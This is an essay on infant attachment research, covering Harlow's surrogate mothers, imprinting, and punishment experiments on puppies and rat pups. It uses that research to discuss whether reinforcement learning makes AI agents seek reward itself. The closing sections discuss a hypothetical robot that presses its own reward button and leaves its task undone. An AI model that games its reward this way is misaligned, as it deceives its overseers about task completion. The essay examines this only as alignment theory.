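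During their first two weeks, all eight infants had a heating pad wrapped in a gauze diaper on the cage floor, so cloth had accompanied warmth before they could climb. A defender of the secondary-drive account might argue that the warmth made cloth attractive. But the pad lost its hold on most infants once they were strong enough to reach the cloth figure, and this kind of learning would still not explain why months of milk did so little to make the wire figure attractive.

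Harlow had much weaker evidence for his claim about the quality of the attachment. After observing only two infants raised by their own mothers, he judged that a monkey's bond with a cloth figure was as strong as its bond with a real mother, and joked that the figure was the better parent because it never scolded or bit. Even if the bond was strong, the upbringing was seriously harmful. The laboratory's monkeys were physically healthy, but Van der Horst describes them as unable to interact with one another. The ethologist Robert Hinde, who studied animal behaviour in more natural settings, was appalled on a visit to find a room of caged infants making distress calls.

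The harm carried over into the next generation. Some females raised in isolation or with artificial mothers beat and bit their infants or crushed the infants' faces against the cage floor. A cloth figure evidently provided a refuge, but it could not teach a monkey how to live with other monkeys. The experiments show what an infant becomes attached to, but not everything it needs.

### Following without feeding

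The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had already described attachment without food in birds. In a 1937 paper on imprinting, he reported that newly hatched geese and similar birds attach themselves to a conspicuous moving object, usually their mother but sometimes a person. These birds can walk and feed themselves within hours of hatching, so they rely less on a parent for food. In laboratories, they have followed cubes, boards and foam-rubber blocks that never fed them.

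Imprinted birds do more than follow the object they imprinted on. *Infantile attachment* (Rajecki, Lamb and Obmascher, 1978) reviews an experiment in which ducklings kept as far as possible from a frightening rag doll. But when the green cube they had imprinted on stood between them and the doll, they approached the cube, even though this brought them closer to the doll. In another experiment, ducklings that had imprinted on a foam block dominated other ducklings while the block was in view and fled from them when it was not.

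An experiment on chicks separates this sort of comfort from the attraction of food. Marley and Morse took chicks away from their companions and put them in a chamber where they had learned to peck a key for food. At first the chicks pecked eagerly and made no distress calls. After about an hour, when they were full, they stopped pecking and began making distress calls, as chicks do when they are alone. The key was valuable to them while they were hungry, but it gave them no lasting security.

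Lorenz's account of how imprinting works has fared worse. He held that it happens only within a very short period, that particular features of an object trigger it, and that it cannot be undone or replaced. Rajecki and colleagues conclude that later research contradicted all of these claims. The American researcher Eckhard Hess continued to defend a critical period with sharp limits set by the bird's genes. Patrick Bateson objected that its length depends heavily on the young bird's experience. This is why many researchers now prefer the term "sensitive period", meaning a time when an attachment forms most readily.

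Monkeys seem to have something similar, although the evidence is mixed. Harlow kept four infants without any artificial mother until they were 250 days old, then attached cubicles containing both figures to their cages. The infants screamed, tried to escape and stayed as far from the figures as they could. This began to subside within 12 to 48 hours, and within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth figure. After about two months, its presence halved their distress in the open field. In 1958 Harlow considered it beyond question that they had come to love it. But according to the 1959 article, they soon lost interest in the figure after being separated from it. The article's conclusion was that they could no longer form a lasting tie.

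Four animals are too few to support that conclusion. As Harlow pointed out in 1958, these monkeys were also about three months older when they got the figures than the others had been when they lost them. Nobody knew how much a monkey of that age would normally cling. It is safer to infer that both the timing and the kind of contact affect an attachment.

Familiarity may matter more than any particular feature. One monkey was born a month early, before the workshop had made a face for its cloth figure, and spent 180 days with a figure whose head was a plain wooden ball. Harlow then gave it two figures with painted faces. The monkey turned both heads around until it saw only the blank backs, and did so again each time the experimenter turned them forward. Later it pulled the heads off. One monkey is weak evidence, but this one seems to have preferred the blank head it knew to a painted face.

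### Puppies and babies in Glasgow

Experiments with dogs tested more directly whether attachment to a person depends on being fed by that person. In 1954 A. J. Brodbeck briefly reported an experiment in which a person fed half of the puppies by hand and a machine fed the rest. All the puppies had the same amount of human contact. John Paul Scott's 1962 review *Critical Periods in Behavioral Development* reports that both groups became equally attached to people. A later study by other researchers found only one difference between the groups, which was that hand-fed puppies yelped more at the sight of the experimenter.

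Hunger can still affect how strongly a puppy responds. Rajecki and colleagues describe an experiment in which handlers let some month-old puppies eat freely and limited others to two five-minute meals a day. The underfed puppies were more attracted to their handler and avoided the handler less. The secondary-drive account would explain this well, because food relieves more hunger in an underfed animal. But the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that hungry young animals seek company for protection. Brodbeck's comparison is better evidence on the source of attachment because it varied who did the feeding.

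The main evidence on babies comes from a study of 60 infants in Glasgow. tutor2u's *Stages of Attachment Identified by Schaffer* describes how Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson visited the infants at home every month and looked for distress when they were separated from particular people. The babies were more likely to become attached to people who responded sensitively to their signals than to those who spent the most time with them. By ten months, most had several attachments, including to fathers, siblings and other relatives.

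According to Rajecki and colleagues, 22% of the babies had formed strong attachments to people who had never taken part in their physical care, and a further 17% to people who seldom did. The combined 39% is a serious problem for a theory that attachment comes from physical care. Some of these babies may also have been attached to whoever fed them, because a baby can be attached to several people at once.

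Schaffer and Emerson could not assign which adult fed each baby and which only played with it, so other differences between the adults may explain part of the result. They also relied heavily on mothers' reports of how their babies reacted to everyday separations. The Glasgow study shows that babies in ordinary families often form attachments that don't match who provides their physical care, but it cannot show on its own what those attachments depend on. Sensitive responding may itself involve many small rewards.

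### Clinging to what hurts

If infants learned to love whatever brought relief, they should learn to avoid whatever brought pain. Experimenters tested this by shocking, chilling or striking young animals near an object they might become attached to, and sometimes by having the object itself cause the pain.

Kovach and Hess (1963) let chicks follow a moving object for 15 minutes, either without shocks or with shocks of varying strength. At 14 and 18 hours after hatching, even the strongest shocks did not reduce following, and weaker ones increased it somewhat. At 32 hours, all the shocks reduced following, but only the strongest did so significantly. By Rajecki and colleagues' count, two of the nine combinations of age and shock clearly reduced following, both in the older chicks.

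Birds that follow an object while being shocked might only be agitated, so their later choices are better evidence of attachment. In one study, ducklings met one object that always came with shocks and another that never did. In a later test without shocks, they strongly preferred the safe object, although both objects had reduced their distress calls by about the same amount. In a second study, ducklings preferred the object they had met under shock to an unfamiliar rotating light. Pain therefore affected which object the ducklings preferred but did not stop them from becoming attached to the one paired with shocks.

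When experimenters shocked ducklings each time they followed a familiar object, rather than regardless of what they did, the birds stopped following it. Once the shocks ended, following returned to its earlier level without retraining. The punishment had suppressed the behaviour without removing the attachment.

Rajecki's own laboratory used the attachment object itself to hit chicks. The chicks lived in cages with a stuffed glove. In 12 sessions, an experimenter wearing an identical glove hit some of them every ten seconds for two and a half minutes, hard enough to knock them over or bounce them off a wall. These chicks gave many distress calls and tried to escape. They also gave three times as many contentment calls as chicks that spent the sessions with a motionless glove, but only half as many as chicks that the experimenter stroked with the glove. When the experimenters took the gloves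 out of the home cages, all three groups reacted like chicks that had lost a companion.

The glove's movement may explain some of this, because moving objects attract chicks. The motionless glove was also a weak comparison, since it did nothing a chick could respond to. But the chicks' distress at separation is hard to explain if the beatings had prevented attachment.

Harlow's laboratory obtained a similar result with monkeys. Leonard Rosenblum and Harlow (1963) built a cloth figure that blew compressed air at infant monkeys, which monkeys find extremely unpleasant. The blasts averaged 45 seconds in every half-hour and began on the day the infants first encountered the figure. These infants clung to it for an average of 18.2 hours a day, compared with 16.6 hours for infants whose figure had no air jet.

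Later figures shook violently, threw the infant off or pushed out brass spikes, but were no more effective at driving the infants away. Suomi told Van der Horst in an interview that infants returned as soon as the figure went back to normal. Infants also kept trying to reach real mothers that beat them. In one social preference test, these infants favoured their mothers more strongly than other infants favoured theirs.

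Harlow and Harlow later called this a way of enhancing attachment, but the extra 1.6 hours don't establish that. Frightened infants cling, and these infants had only one thing to cling to. The air blasts may have increased their need for a refuge without making them value this particular figure more. Still, pain from the figure clearly did not teach them to stay away.

Punishment from a person had less uniform effects in dogs. Fisher (1955) treated four groups of puppies differently from about three to 16 weeks of age. The first group had half an hour of friendly contact with a person each weekday. The second had the same contact, plus another half-hour in which the same person punished any approach with rough handling, a switch or electric shocks. The third had only the punishment, and the fourth never met a human. The table shows how long each group stayed near the person in later tests,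 as a percentage of the first group's time.

| Treatment | At 12–13 weeks | At 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness only | 100% | 100% |
| Kindness and punishment | 231% | 141% |
| No human contact | Not tested | 53% |
| Punishment only | Not tested | 37% |

The puppies that had met with both kindness and cruelty sought out the person most. But those that had only been punished spent less time near the person than puppies that had never met one, and three of the six did not approach at all. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Rajecki and colleagues that no evidence showed maltreatment materially interfering with attachment. They argue that punishment can change how often an animal approaches, as it did with the ducklings, without changing the underlying bond. That may be true of Fisher's puppies too, but the test measured only approach. Attachment can survive a great deal of punishment,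 but this experiment doesn't show whether it can form in dogs from punishment alone.

### The age at which pain begins to repel

Newborn rat pups can't see or hear, and they find their mother by a smell that they have to learn. Regina Sullivan and colleagues paired a new odour with a mild electric shock, which teaches adult rats to fear the odour. *Good Memories of Bad Events in Infancy* (2000) reports that pups about eight days old learned to approach the odour, while older pups learned to avoid it. The change from approach to avoidance comes at about ten days, when pups are becoming able to leave the nest.

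The younger pups felt the shock and reacted to it. They could also learn to avoid things, since Jerry Rudy and Martin Cheatle had found in 1977 that two-day-old pups avoided an odour that had come before an illness. Their learning seems to be selective. An odour that accompanies pain on the skin becomes attractive, which may help a pup whose only mother sometimes treads on it.

Sullivan's group traced the change partly to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning fear, and to the stress hormone corticosterone, which stays low in very young pups. Giving eight-day-old pups extra corticosterone made them learn to avoid the odour. In 2006 Stephanie Moriceau and Sullivan reported that the mother's presence kept corticosterone low in somewhat older pups, and that these pups again learned to approach an odour paired with shock. In pups a little over two weeks old, her presence no longer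 had this effect.

Approaching an odour is only one part of attachment, which also includes using something as a refuge and protesting when it disappears. The rat experiments are still valuable because they vary the pup's state while keeping the shock the same. The shock can make an odour attractive or repellent, depending on the pup's age, its hormones and whether its mother is there.

### Children whose parents hurt them

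Nobody can ethically run such experiments on children. When Rajecki and colleagues reviewed the literature on child abuse in 1978, they found mostly case reports and anecdotes. Some described stronger attachment in abused children and others weaker attachment, so the reviewers drew no conclusion.

Researchers later obtained better evidence from the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure that Mary Ainsworth developed. A parent leaves a child of about one year in an unfamiliar room and then returns, while observers record what the child does. Many children seek comfort and then go back to playing. Others avoid the parent or remain upset. Some show what researchers call disorganised attachment. They might approach with their head turned away, freeze halfway, or look afraid of the parent.

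Marinus van IJzendoorn, Carlo Schuengel and Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg combined earlier studies in *Disorganized Attachment in Early Childhood* (1999) and found disorganised attachment in about 15% of children in ordinary middle-class samples and 48% of children whose parents maltreated them. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Chantal Cyr and colleagues also found far more disorganisation among maltreated children. But the rate among children who faced five social and economic risks, such as poverty and a parent's low education, was not significantly lower than the rate among maltreated children. Disorganised attachment can therefore develop without maltreatment.

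A disorganised child is still attached, as the pattern usually combines seeking the parent with fear of the parent. This fits the animal evidence that maltreatment does not simply abolish attachment, but it also shows that maltreatment can greatly damage the relationship. The percentages describe the form the relationship takes. They are weaker evidence that an attachment exists at all, because the procedure sorts nearly every child into some category of attachment.

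### Bowlby's behavioural system

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby wanted a theory that could explain why children become attached to people who do not feed them, and even to people who hurt them. He had studied children separated from their parents, and became interested in animal behaviour around 1951 through Lorenz's work on goslings. Hinde put him in touch with Harlow in 1957, and the surrogate experiments gave Bowlby's theory the experimental support it had lacked.

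Bowlby proposed that attachment has its own behavioural system. Cassidy's *Attachment and Object Relations Theories and the Concept of Independent Behavioral Systems* defines such a system as a set of species-typical behaviours that leads to predictable outcomes, at least one of which helps the individual to reproduce. The system has its own motivation, so it does not need hunger or another drive to power it. For attachment, the predictable outcome is closeness to a particular person.

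Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment and loss*, explains how a system of this kind could keep a child near its mother without the child having any idea of danger. In the simplest version, the child becomes more likely to move towards her the further away she is. Suppose a toddler in a familiar room is comfortable up to five metres from its mother. At three metres it plays, and at seven it goes back to her or cries. If a loud noise shortens the comfortable distance to one metre, the toddler will hurry back from three metres, even though its mother is no further away than before.

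Illness, tiredness, hunger and separation can shorten that distance too. Closeness switches the behaviour off, and exploration can begin. Bowlby treated exploration as a separate system that novelty switches on and familiarity switches off. This accounts for why monkeys in Harlow's open-field test went back and forth between the cloth figure and the objects in the room. A monkey that has reached its cloth figure feels safe enough to explore, and a fright will send it back.

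The mother has a matching system that makes her fetch a child who strays or cries. At first she does nearly all the work of keeping them together. Human children become mobile at around six months, but Bowlby thought they could not reliably stay close enough by themselves until about the end of their third year. The child's actions look different but usually all bring the two together, since crying and smiling bring the mother to the child, while following and clinging bring the child to the mother.

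Bowlby thought this closeness evolved because it protected infants, above all from predators. An infant doesn't need to want protection to get it, because it seeks a particular individual who, over evolutionary time, was usually safe to be near. If that individual is the source of the danger, the same system drives the infant towards the person causing it pain, as happened with the monkeys and the air-blast figure.

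Bowlby also had to explain how an infant settles on one person. Rajecki and colleagues list four processes from his theory. Infants are inclined from the start to look at certain patterns and at moving things. They learn by exposure to tell the familiar from the strange. They tend to approach what is familiar and, later, to withdraw from what is strange. They also repeat behaviour more or less often depending on its results. Bowlby's theory thus still included reinforcement, but food had no special role in it.

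One explanation of the sensitive period is that animals grow warier of strange things as they get older. A very young bird or monkey can become familiar with almost anything near it, but an older one is likely to flee from a new object before it can become familiar with it, as Harlow's late group did at first. On this view, the period closes as fear increases and as the animal becomes familiar with something else. It therefore has no fixed end, and patient exposure can sometimes reopen it.

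Bowlby's theory of an attachment system could be disproved, unlike the curiosity drive. Bowlby named conditions that an experimenter can set in advance, such as distance, a frightening object or an unfamiliar room, and predicted what would follow. A monkey that ran to its cloth figure when calm and away from it when scared would have counted against the theory.

Other parts of Bowlby's theory are less secure. He thought that an infant's systems evolved to work in the environment its species normally lived in, but Rajecki and colleagues object that infants also attach themselves to foam blocks, wooden heads and gloves that hit them. Bowlby could reply that the few features these objects share with a parent, such as movement, softness or constant presence, are enough for attachment. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to predict which objects infants won't attach to.

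An existing attachment explains why an infant runs to its mother when she hurts it, but the monkeys with the air-blast figure were hurt from the first meeting and had no earlier bond. Bowlby's fourth process implies that bad results should weaken an infant's tendency to approach a figure, but the air blasts did not do this. In Robert Cairns's simpler theory, an animal becomes attached to whatever is conspicuous and constantly present, because so much of its behaviour comes to depend on that thing being there. Pain makes no direct difference, though it may make an object more noticeable. This theory predicts the air-blast result better than Bowlby's does, but it does not easily explain why monkeys raised with only a wire figure took no comfort from it, even though it was beside them every day from birth.

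## What the attachment record refutes and what it leaves standing

The attachment experiments refute the claim that infants become attached to whoever feeds them, but not the broader claim that rewards create attachments, because food is only one possible reward. Three explanations of the results remain possible.

The contact-reward explanation is that drive theorists had the wrong list of rewards. On this view, soft contact is rewarding in itself, as the sight of a moving object is for a duckling, and infants become attached to whatever provides such rewards. The special-rules explanation is that attachment is learned in its own way, so its object depends on what an infant meets, at what age and with what cues, and not on how much reward the infant has had. The remaining explanation is functional autonomy, psychologist Gordon Allport's term for a motive that persists after the rewards that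 produced it have stopped.

Functional autonomy concerns how an attachment lasts, while the other two explanations concern how it forms, so more than one could be true. The table compares each explanation with five of the findings.

| Finding | Contact reward | Special rules | Functional autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys that drank from a wire figure preferred a cloth one | Expected | Expected if softness is a cue | No prediction |
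| Monkeys that had only a wire figure took no comfort from it | Expected | Unexpected if exposure is enough | No prediction |
| Monkeys clung to a figure that blew air at them | Possible if contact outweighs the air | Expected | No prediction |
| Rat pups approached an odour paired with shock at eight days old but avoided it when older | Unexpected | Expected | No prediction |
| Monkeys still ran to the cloth figure months after separation | Expected, since the cloth was still soft | Expected | Expected |

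The last finding fits all three explanations. The monkeys that had only a wire figure are evidence against the idea that exposure is enough. The contact-reward explanation has trouble with the rat pups, because no fixed list of rewards can explain why the same shock had opposite effects at different ages.

### A longer list of rewards

The psychologist Jacob Gewirtz proposed a new learning theory of attachment in 1969. According to LibreTexts' *How do we draw Gewirtz's theory of attachment?*, its primary reinforcers, which work without earlier learning, include warmth, safety and physical comfort as well as food. As in the secondary-drive account, the caregiver comes to signal that one of these is coming. The baby responds by watching, making sounds and wriggling, which reinforces the caregiver for picking it up. On this theory, a cloth figure that offers comfort all day could easily matter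 more than a wire one that offers only milk.

Rajecki and colleagues objected that infants also become attached to things that hurt them. They argued that if punishment doesn't prevent a bond, positive reinforcement is probably not necessary for one either. This doesn't follow, because an infant that added up its rewards and punishments might well have stayed with the air-blast figure. The figure blew air only 2.5% of the time. The rest of the time it was as soft as any other cloth figure, and the infants had no alternative. When animals did have a choice, punishment affected what they chose.

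An experiment on dogs is harder for Gewirtz to explain. In 1962 Stanley and Elliot let six-month-old basenjis run to a person across an open space. The person stroked and nuzzled half the dogs when they arrived and ignored the rest. After 25 days, the ignored dogs were running more than twice as fast as the others. If stroking is what draws dogs to people, the stroked dogs should have run faster. A learning theorist could reply that these dogs had had their fill of contact, as a fed rat has of food. Speed also measures eagerness at that moment, not necessarily attachment.

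The best evidence that an attachment object is a reward comes from birds. *Imprinting and Attachment* (Bateson, 2017) describes an experiment that Bateson and E. P. Reese published in 1969. They took chicks and wild mallard ducklings from a dark incubator and gave them a pedal that switched on a flashing, rotating light, the kind of object on which these birds readily imprint. The birds quickly learned to press the pedal. They had not yet formed an attachment, and the light had never accompanied food, so a learned drive could not explain why the light was reinforcing.

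This also answers a possible charge of circularity. If clinging were the only evidence that infants find contact rewarding, saying that "infants cling to what rewards them" would explain as little as saying that a curiosity drive causes curiosity. The pedal lets an experimenter measure how rewarding the light is separately from whether the bird follows it.

### Rewards that depend on age and experience

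The same experiment also supports the special-rules explanation. A chick's age and earlier experience affected how it learned to press the pedal in the same way that they affect imprinting. The light's value as a reward therefore depended on the chick's stage of development and what the chick had already seen, unlike that of a fixed reward such as sugar.

What attracts a chick also changes without any obvious change in reward. Bateson describes chicks that had trained with either a flashing box or a stuffed jungle fowl, the ancestor of the domestic chicken. At a day old, they had no overall preference between the two. By the second day the fowl was more attractive, and even birds that had imprinted on the box shifted towards it. The chicks were responding to features around the head, and the heads of a stuffed duck and a small predator worked just as well. Experience matters too, since a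 lone chick can become familiar enough with even the walls of its cage to end its sensitive period.

The contact-reward and special-rules explanations of imprinting are therefore compatible. A young bird works to see certain objects. Innate cues, age and familiarity determine which ones. This is less certain for mammals, and Rajecki and colleagues warn against assuming that chicks and human babies form bonds by the same process.

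### Relief from fear

In *A learning theory of attachment* (2020), Bosmans, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues propose that the crucial reward is relief from distress. They compare a parent to the safety signal in a standard experiment, in which a shock follows a tone unless a light comes on with the tone. The animal learns to fear the tone alone but not the tone with the light, and the light can then reduce its fear of other danger signals. Similarly, a parent who reliably comforts a frightened child becomes a signal that distress will soon end.

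When a parent comforts a child, many other things are present, such as chairs and visitors. To explain why the child doesn't become attached to those, Bosmans and colleagues use the idea of preparedness, an inborn readiness to learn some associations faster than others. When experimenters pair pictures with shocks, people learn to fear snakes and spiders faster than flowers and mushrooms, and the fear lasts longer. Babies may similarly need only a few experiences to connect a parent with safety. Bosmans and colleagues offer this tentatively, because nobody knows whether humans are prepared to learn safety.

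Studies of crying provide some evidence that reward shapes attachment behaviour. Mary Ainsworth and Silvia Bell reported in 1972 that babies did not cry more when their mothers responded promptly, which helped persuade attachment researchers that such behaviour isn't learned through reward. Learning theorists criticised the study's methods. Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn addressed the criticisms in a 1987 study and found that babies did cry more over time if their parents responded quickly. In later experiments, Bosmans and colleagues varied how reliably a helper gave successful support, which affected how much participants trusted the helper.

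These results concern how a child behaves towards a caregiver and how much it trusts them, but they don't show that reward creates the attachment. Bosmans and colleagues assume an innate attachment system and use conditioning to explain part of the difference between secure and insecure children. They also suggest that comfort lowers the stress hormone cortisol and raises oxytocin, which triggers dopamine release, but they acknowledge that no study has directly tested whether these hormones control how secure a child's attachment becomes.

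If relief from fear is the reward, something like drive reduction survives, with fear in place of hunger. This fits the monkeys that got milk but no comfort from a wire figure. It also fits a 1977 experiment on puppies separated from their mothers and littermates, in which a human companion greatly reduced their distress, a soft toy reduced it slightly and food made almost no difference. The air-blast figure is harder to explain this way, because a safety signal should predict that nothing bad will happen. But each blast also ended, possibly while the infant was still holding on, so the figure may have come to signal relief as well as danger.

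### Voles that form pairs

More direct evidence about brain chemistry comes from prairie voles, rodents whose adults form lasting pairs. Researchers test the bond by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger. Williams and colleagues reported in 1994 that oxytocin in the brain made females prefer a male they had lived with briefly but had not mated with. In 2000 Gingrich and colleagues found that blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, kept mated females from forming a preference for their partner. Activating the same receptors produced a preference without mating.

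Dopamine's role suggests that these bonds rely on the same mechanisms as other learning from reward, as the contact-reward explanation predicts. But different mechanisms may create and maintain a bond. Aragona and colleagues found in 2006 that a second type of dopamine receptor became more common in males after they paired, and that blocking it stopped them from attacking unfamiliar females. This gives functional autonomy a possible biological basis, although attacking unfamiliar females is only one part of a pair bond.

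Oxytocin may be less important than the early experiments implied, because Berendzen and colleagues reported in 2023 that voles without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs. Bonds between mating adults are also weak evidence about infant attachment. Chumbley and Steinhoff (2019), in *A computational perspective on social attachment*, think the two kinds of bond may have related biology, but the vole results don't establish this.

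### Motives that outlive their rewards

*The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a former sailor who came to love the sea because it earned him a living. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs the sea, but he craves it more than ever. Allport accepts that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, perhaps out of the bodily tensions of infancy, but he holds that the remaining connection is "historical, not functional", meaning that the old need no longer powers the new motive.

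Allport also had evidence from rats. Some that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Others kept taking a long, difficult path for a time after learning a short one. Willard Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid, which made the rats clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making many more cleaning movements than normal.

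This evidence is weaker than it looks. Later work on incentive learning suggests that the rats that performed when full may not have learned that food was worth less to them in that state. Allport admits that Olson's experiment doesn't show whether the cleaning became permanent, so it may have been a slowly fading habit rather than a new motive.

The psychologist William McDougall had raised a different objection to an earlier version of the idea. If habits could become motives, well-practised skills such as walking and dressing should become ever stronger motives, and they usually don't. Allport replied that a skill drives behaviour only while it is incomplete. A child who is learning to walk walks for its own sake, and an artist never finishes mastering art. Allport's reply works reasonably well for crafts and careers, but it's hard to see what an infant monkey would be trying to complete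 by clinging to a cloth figure.

The attachment experiments give functional autonomy only limited support. Functional autonomy cannot explain why monkeys initially preferred cloth, and milk did not create an attachment to the wire figure that could have persisted without it. Harlow's finding that monkeys remained attached 18 months after separation is more relevant. It counts against Robert Cairns's theory, which implies that an attachment should weaken during a long separation as other things take over the figure's role. But the figure was just as soft when the monkeys got it back, so their attachment may still have depended on contact. A better test would permanently remove the contact but leave the figure in view. Harlow came closest to this when he put the figure under a clear box, where it still gave the monkeys some comfort.

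### Simulated infants

Simulations cannot show how real infants become attached, but they can show which assumptions are enough to produce similar behaviour. Zhou, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*, built an infant that gets no reward for closeness as such. It moves along a row of ten squares with a caregiver at one end. While content, it earns more reward the further away it explores, but it is also more likely to meet a hazard that distresses it. While distressed, it receives a penalty that grows over time. Its total reward at each step is

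$$R=\alpha R_{\text{env}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{social}}$$

The first term covers exploration and distress. The second applies only in the caregiver's square, where comforting a distressed infant is worth +1, punishing it −1 and ignoring it 0. Comfort also ends the distress at once. Without comfort, the infant calms down by itself. The experimenters gave each infant a fixed chance of doing so at each step, between 2% and 20%, so the slowest took about 50 steps on average and the fastest about five.

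When the caregiver always comforted them, infants that were slow to calm down learned to explore, and to return when distressed. Those comforted on only 10% of steps spent more of their time in distress waiting beside the caregiver. Those the caregiver always punished kept away from it when distressed and explored cautiously. Zhou and colleagues compare these patterns to secure, anxious and avoidant attachment. Infants that calmed down quickly stayed far from the caregiver whatever it did.

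Changing α, which sets the weight of social rewards, had little effect on where the infants went. This suggests they returned mainly because comfort ended their distress, and less for the additional reward of being comforted. A related simulation, *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?*, compared infants with and without a built-in reward for closeness. Infants without the reward still developed attachment-like behaviour. Adding it made some of the infants' overall behaviour more realistic but distorted the patterns within subgroups.

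An agent therefore does not need a built-in reward for closeness to use a caregiver as a refuge. But Zhou and colleagues' simulated infants had only one caregiver, so they could not show a preference for a particular individual, which is central to attachment. They also trained for five million steps (10,000 episodes of 500), whereas a duckling can imprint within hours of hatching. Unlike the monkeys with the air-blast figure, they avoided a punishing caregiver, though the comparison is not quite fair because their caregiver never offered any comfort.

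Chumbley and Steinhoff simulated a child that keeps seeking out adults who don't reward it for doing so. The child finds closeness rewarding and learns how each adult responds. It also has an instinct to approach, which grows stronger after every rewarding contact, even if approaching did not cause the contact. Some of the adults allow closeness only when the child holds back. Without the instinct, the child learned not to approach them. But when adults departed from their usual pattern 20% of the time, a child with a strong enough instinct kept approaching every kind of adult, including those who usually neglected it. The model combines reward with special rules. Because Chumbley and Steinhoff built the instinct in, its effect is not a discovery about children.

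In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) show one way behaviour could outlive its rewards. They trained an agent to reach a green square on a small grid. A caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for each arrival, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the agent soon stopped reaching the square, because steps were still penalised and arrivals were no longer rewarded.

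A second agent used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model that predicted them. After the caregiver left, the agent learned from the model's predictions instead and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning on grids with more obstacles. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the internal model only a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often, and in one example it moved in loops.

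This gives Allport's idea a mechanism he didn't provide, but it only partly matches what he had in mind. The behaviour no longer depends on the caregiver, but it still depends on reward, which now comes from inside the agent. Human values might persist in this way, but the simulation doesn't show that they do.

### What the secondary-drive account never claimed

All three explanations, like the secondary-drive account they replace, imply that an infant ends up wanting its mother. Drive theorists claimed that relief from hunger is the reinforcer and that the infant comes to value its mother, who is a cue for that relief. They never claimed that infants value drive reduction itself. In their account, an infant can seek its mother without any idea of reinforcement.

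If Harlow's monkeys had loved the wire figure that fed them, the secondary-drive account would have been confirmed. That result would have shown that reward can create love for a particular object, not that monkeys seek reward for its own sake. The account is therefore not a theory of reward-seeking, and its failure does not directly refute one, either for monkeys or for language models.

The failure of drive-reduction theory is evidence about what reinforces behaviour, since contact mattered much more than milk. It is also evidence about credit assignment, which is how a learner determines which of the things present before or during a reward should gain value from it. A monkey drinking from the wire figure saw its face and felt its mesh at every meal. If credit went to whatever accompanied relief from hunger, the monkey should have become attached to the figure. Instead, it learned where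 to get milk and left when it had finished.

An experimenter would have to separate comfort from the figure that provides it to find out which one an infant values. An infant that wanted only comfort should accept any equally comforting figure. The monkey that turned painted faces around until it saw a blank head like the one it knew seems to have wanted something more specific. But a familiar figure may also be more comforting, so an infant that wanted only comfort might make the same choice.

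A devaluation test would face a similar difficulty. Frightened infants seek their attachment figure more than calm ones do. This could be because they expect comfort and want it more when they are afraid, or because fear directly activates Bowlby's attachment system, which requires no such expectation. A better test would be to make contact with the figure less comforting in one setting, then see whether a frightened infant still tried to reach the figure in another setting, where it was visible but out of reach. An infant that stopped trying would have been seeking comfort, while one that kept trying might value the figure itself or be approaching it out of habit.

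## Arguments over whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers

In the secondary-drive account, an infant whose hunger is relieved learns to value its mother rather than the relief. In 2022 Alex Turner made a similar argument about artificial intelligence, that reward changes what an agent does and comes to care about, but the agent usually won't care much about the reward itself. This went against many textbooks on reinforcement learning, which describe the agent's job as maximising reward.

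Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward-optimising robot that had been rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin would rather get the reward and leave the rubbish on the floor than bin the rubbish and get nothing. An agent could fit this definition without representing reward, whereas Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker only if it represents its grader or reward.

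### Why reward might not become the goal

Turner's first premise is that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as noticing that the pizza shop was nearby. Nothing in this process creates thoughts about reward. The policy gradient is similar, since it makes a rewarded action more likely in the same situation, whatever computation in the network produced that action.

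The second premise is that early in training, the agent's computations are about its task. The robot's network is tracking rubbish, the bin and its own arm, so reward strengthens computations about those things. If the robot were already thinking "binning this will get me a reward", training would strengthen that thought too, and the robot would gradually become a reward optimiser. Turner saw no reason to expect the robot to have that thought. In a room with blue walls, the robot could equally bin rubbish in order to see a blue wall, yet people don't worry that it will end up caring about blue walls.

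The third premise is that an agent with values like these has no reason to seek reward for its own sake. Suppose the robot discovers that a person delivers its rewards by pressing a button, and it considers pressing the button itself. It can foresee that the reward would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and that it would then leave rubbish on the floor. That outcome is bad by its current values, so it doesn't press the button. Turner thinks most people avoid stimulating their own reward circuits for the same reason. Olds's rats, which lacked this foresight, gave up food to press the lever.

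Foresight is important because the robot might press the button by accident before it has any. If it bumped into the button early in training, it would get a reward and press again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

A common counterargument is that training selects agents for getting high reward, so it will produce agents that want high reward. Turner replied that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but this did not become their overriding aim. Selection for reward is also selection for everything that reliably goes with it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting the reward, the goal or red objects. The counterargument is therefore invalid, but this doesn't settle which of these the robot will want.

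Human motives may not all come from reward during a person's lifetime, which weakens the comparison with people. The rat pups' learning from shocks reversed with age, which suggests that evolution also shaped what young animals learn to want. Turner also allowed for exceptions. He expected many agents to care a little about reward, and he guessed that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

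### Juice and shards

Turner and another alignment researcher, Quintin Pope, proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people acquire values. The theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random and have to learn what they do. It also assumes that the brain learns partly by predicting what it is about to sense and partly by reinforcement, through simple innate circuits that respond to things like sugar.

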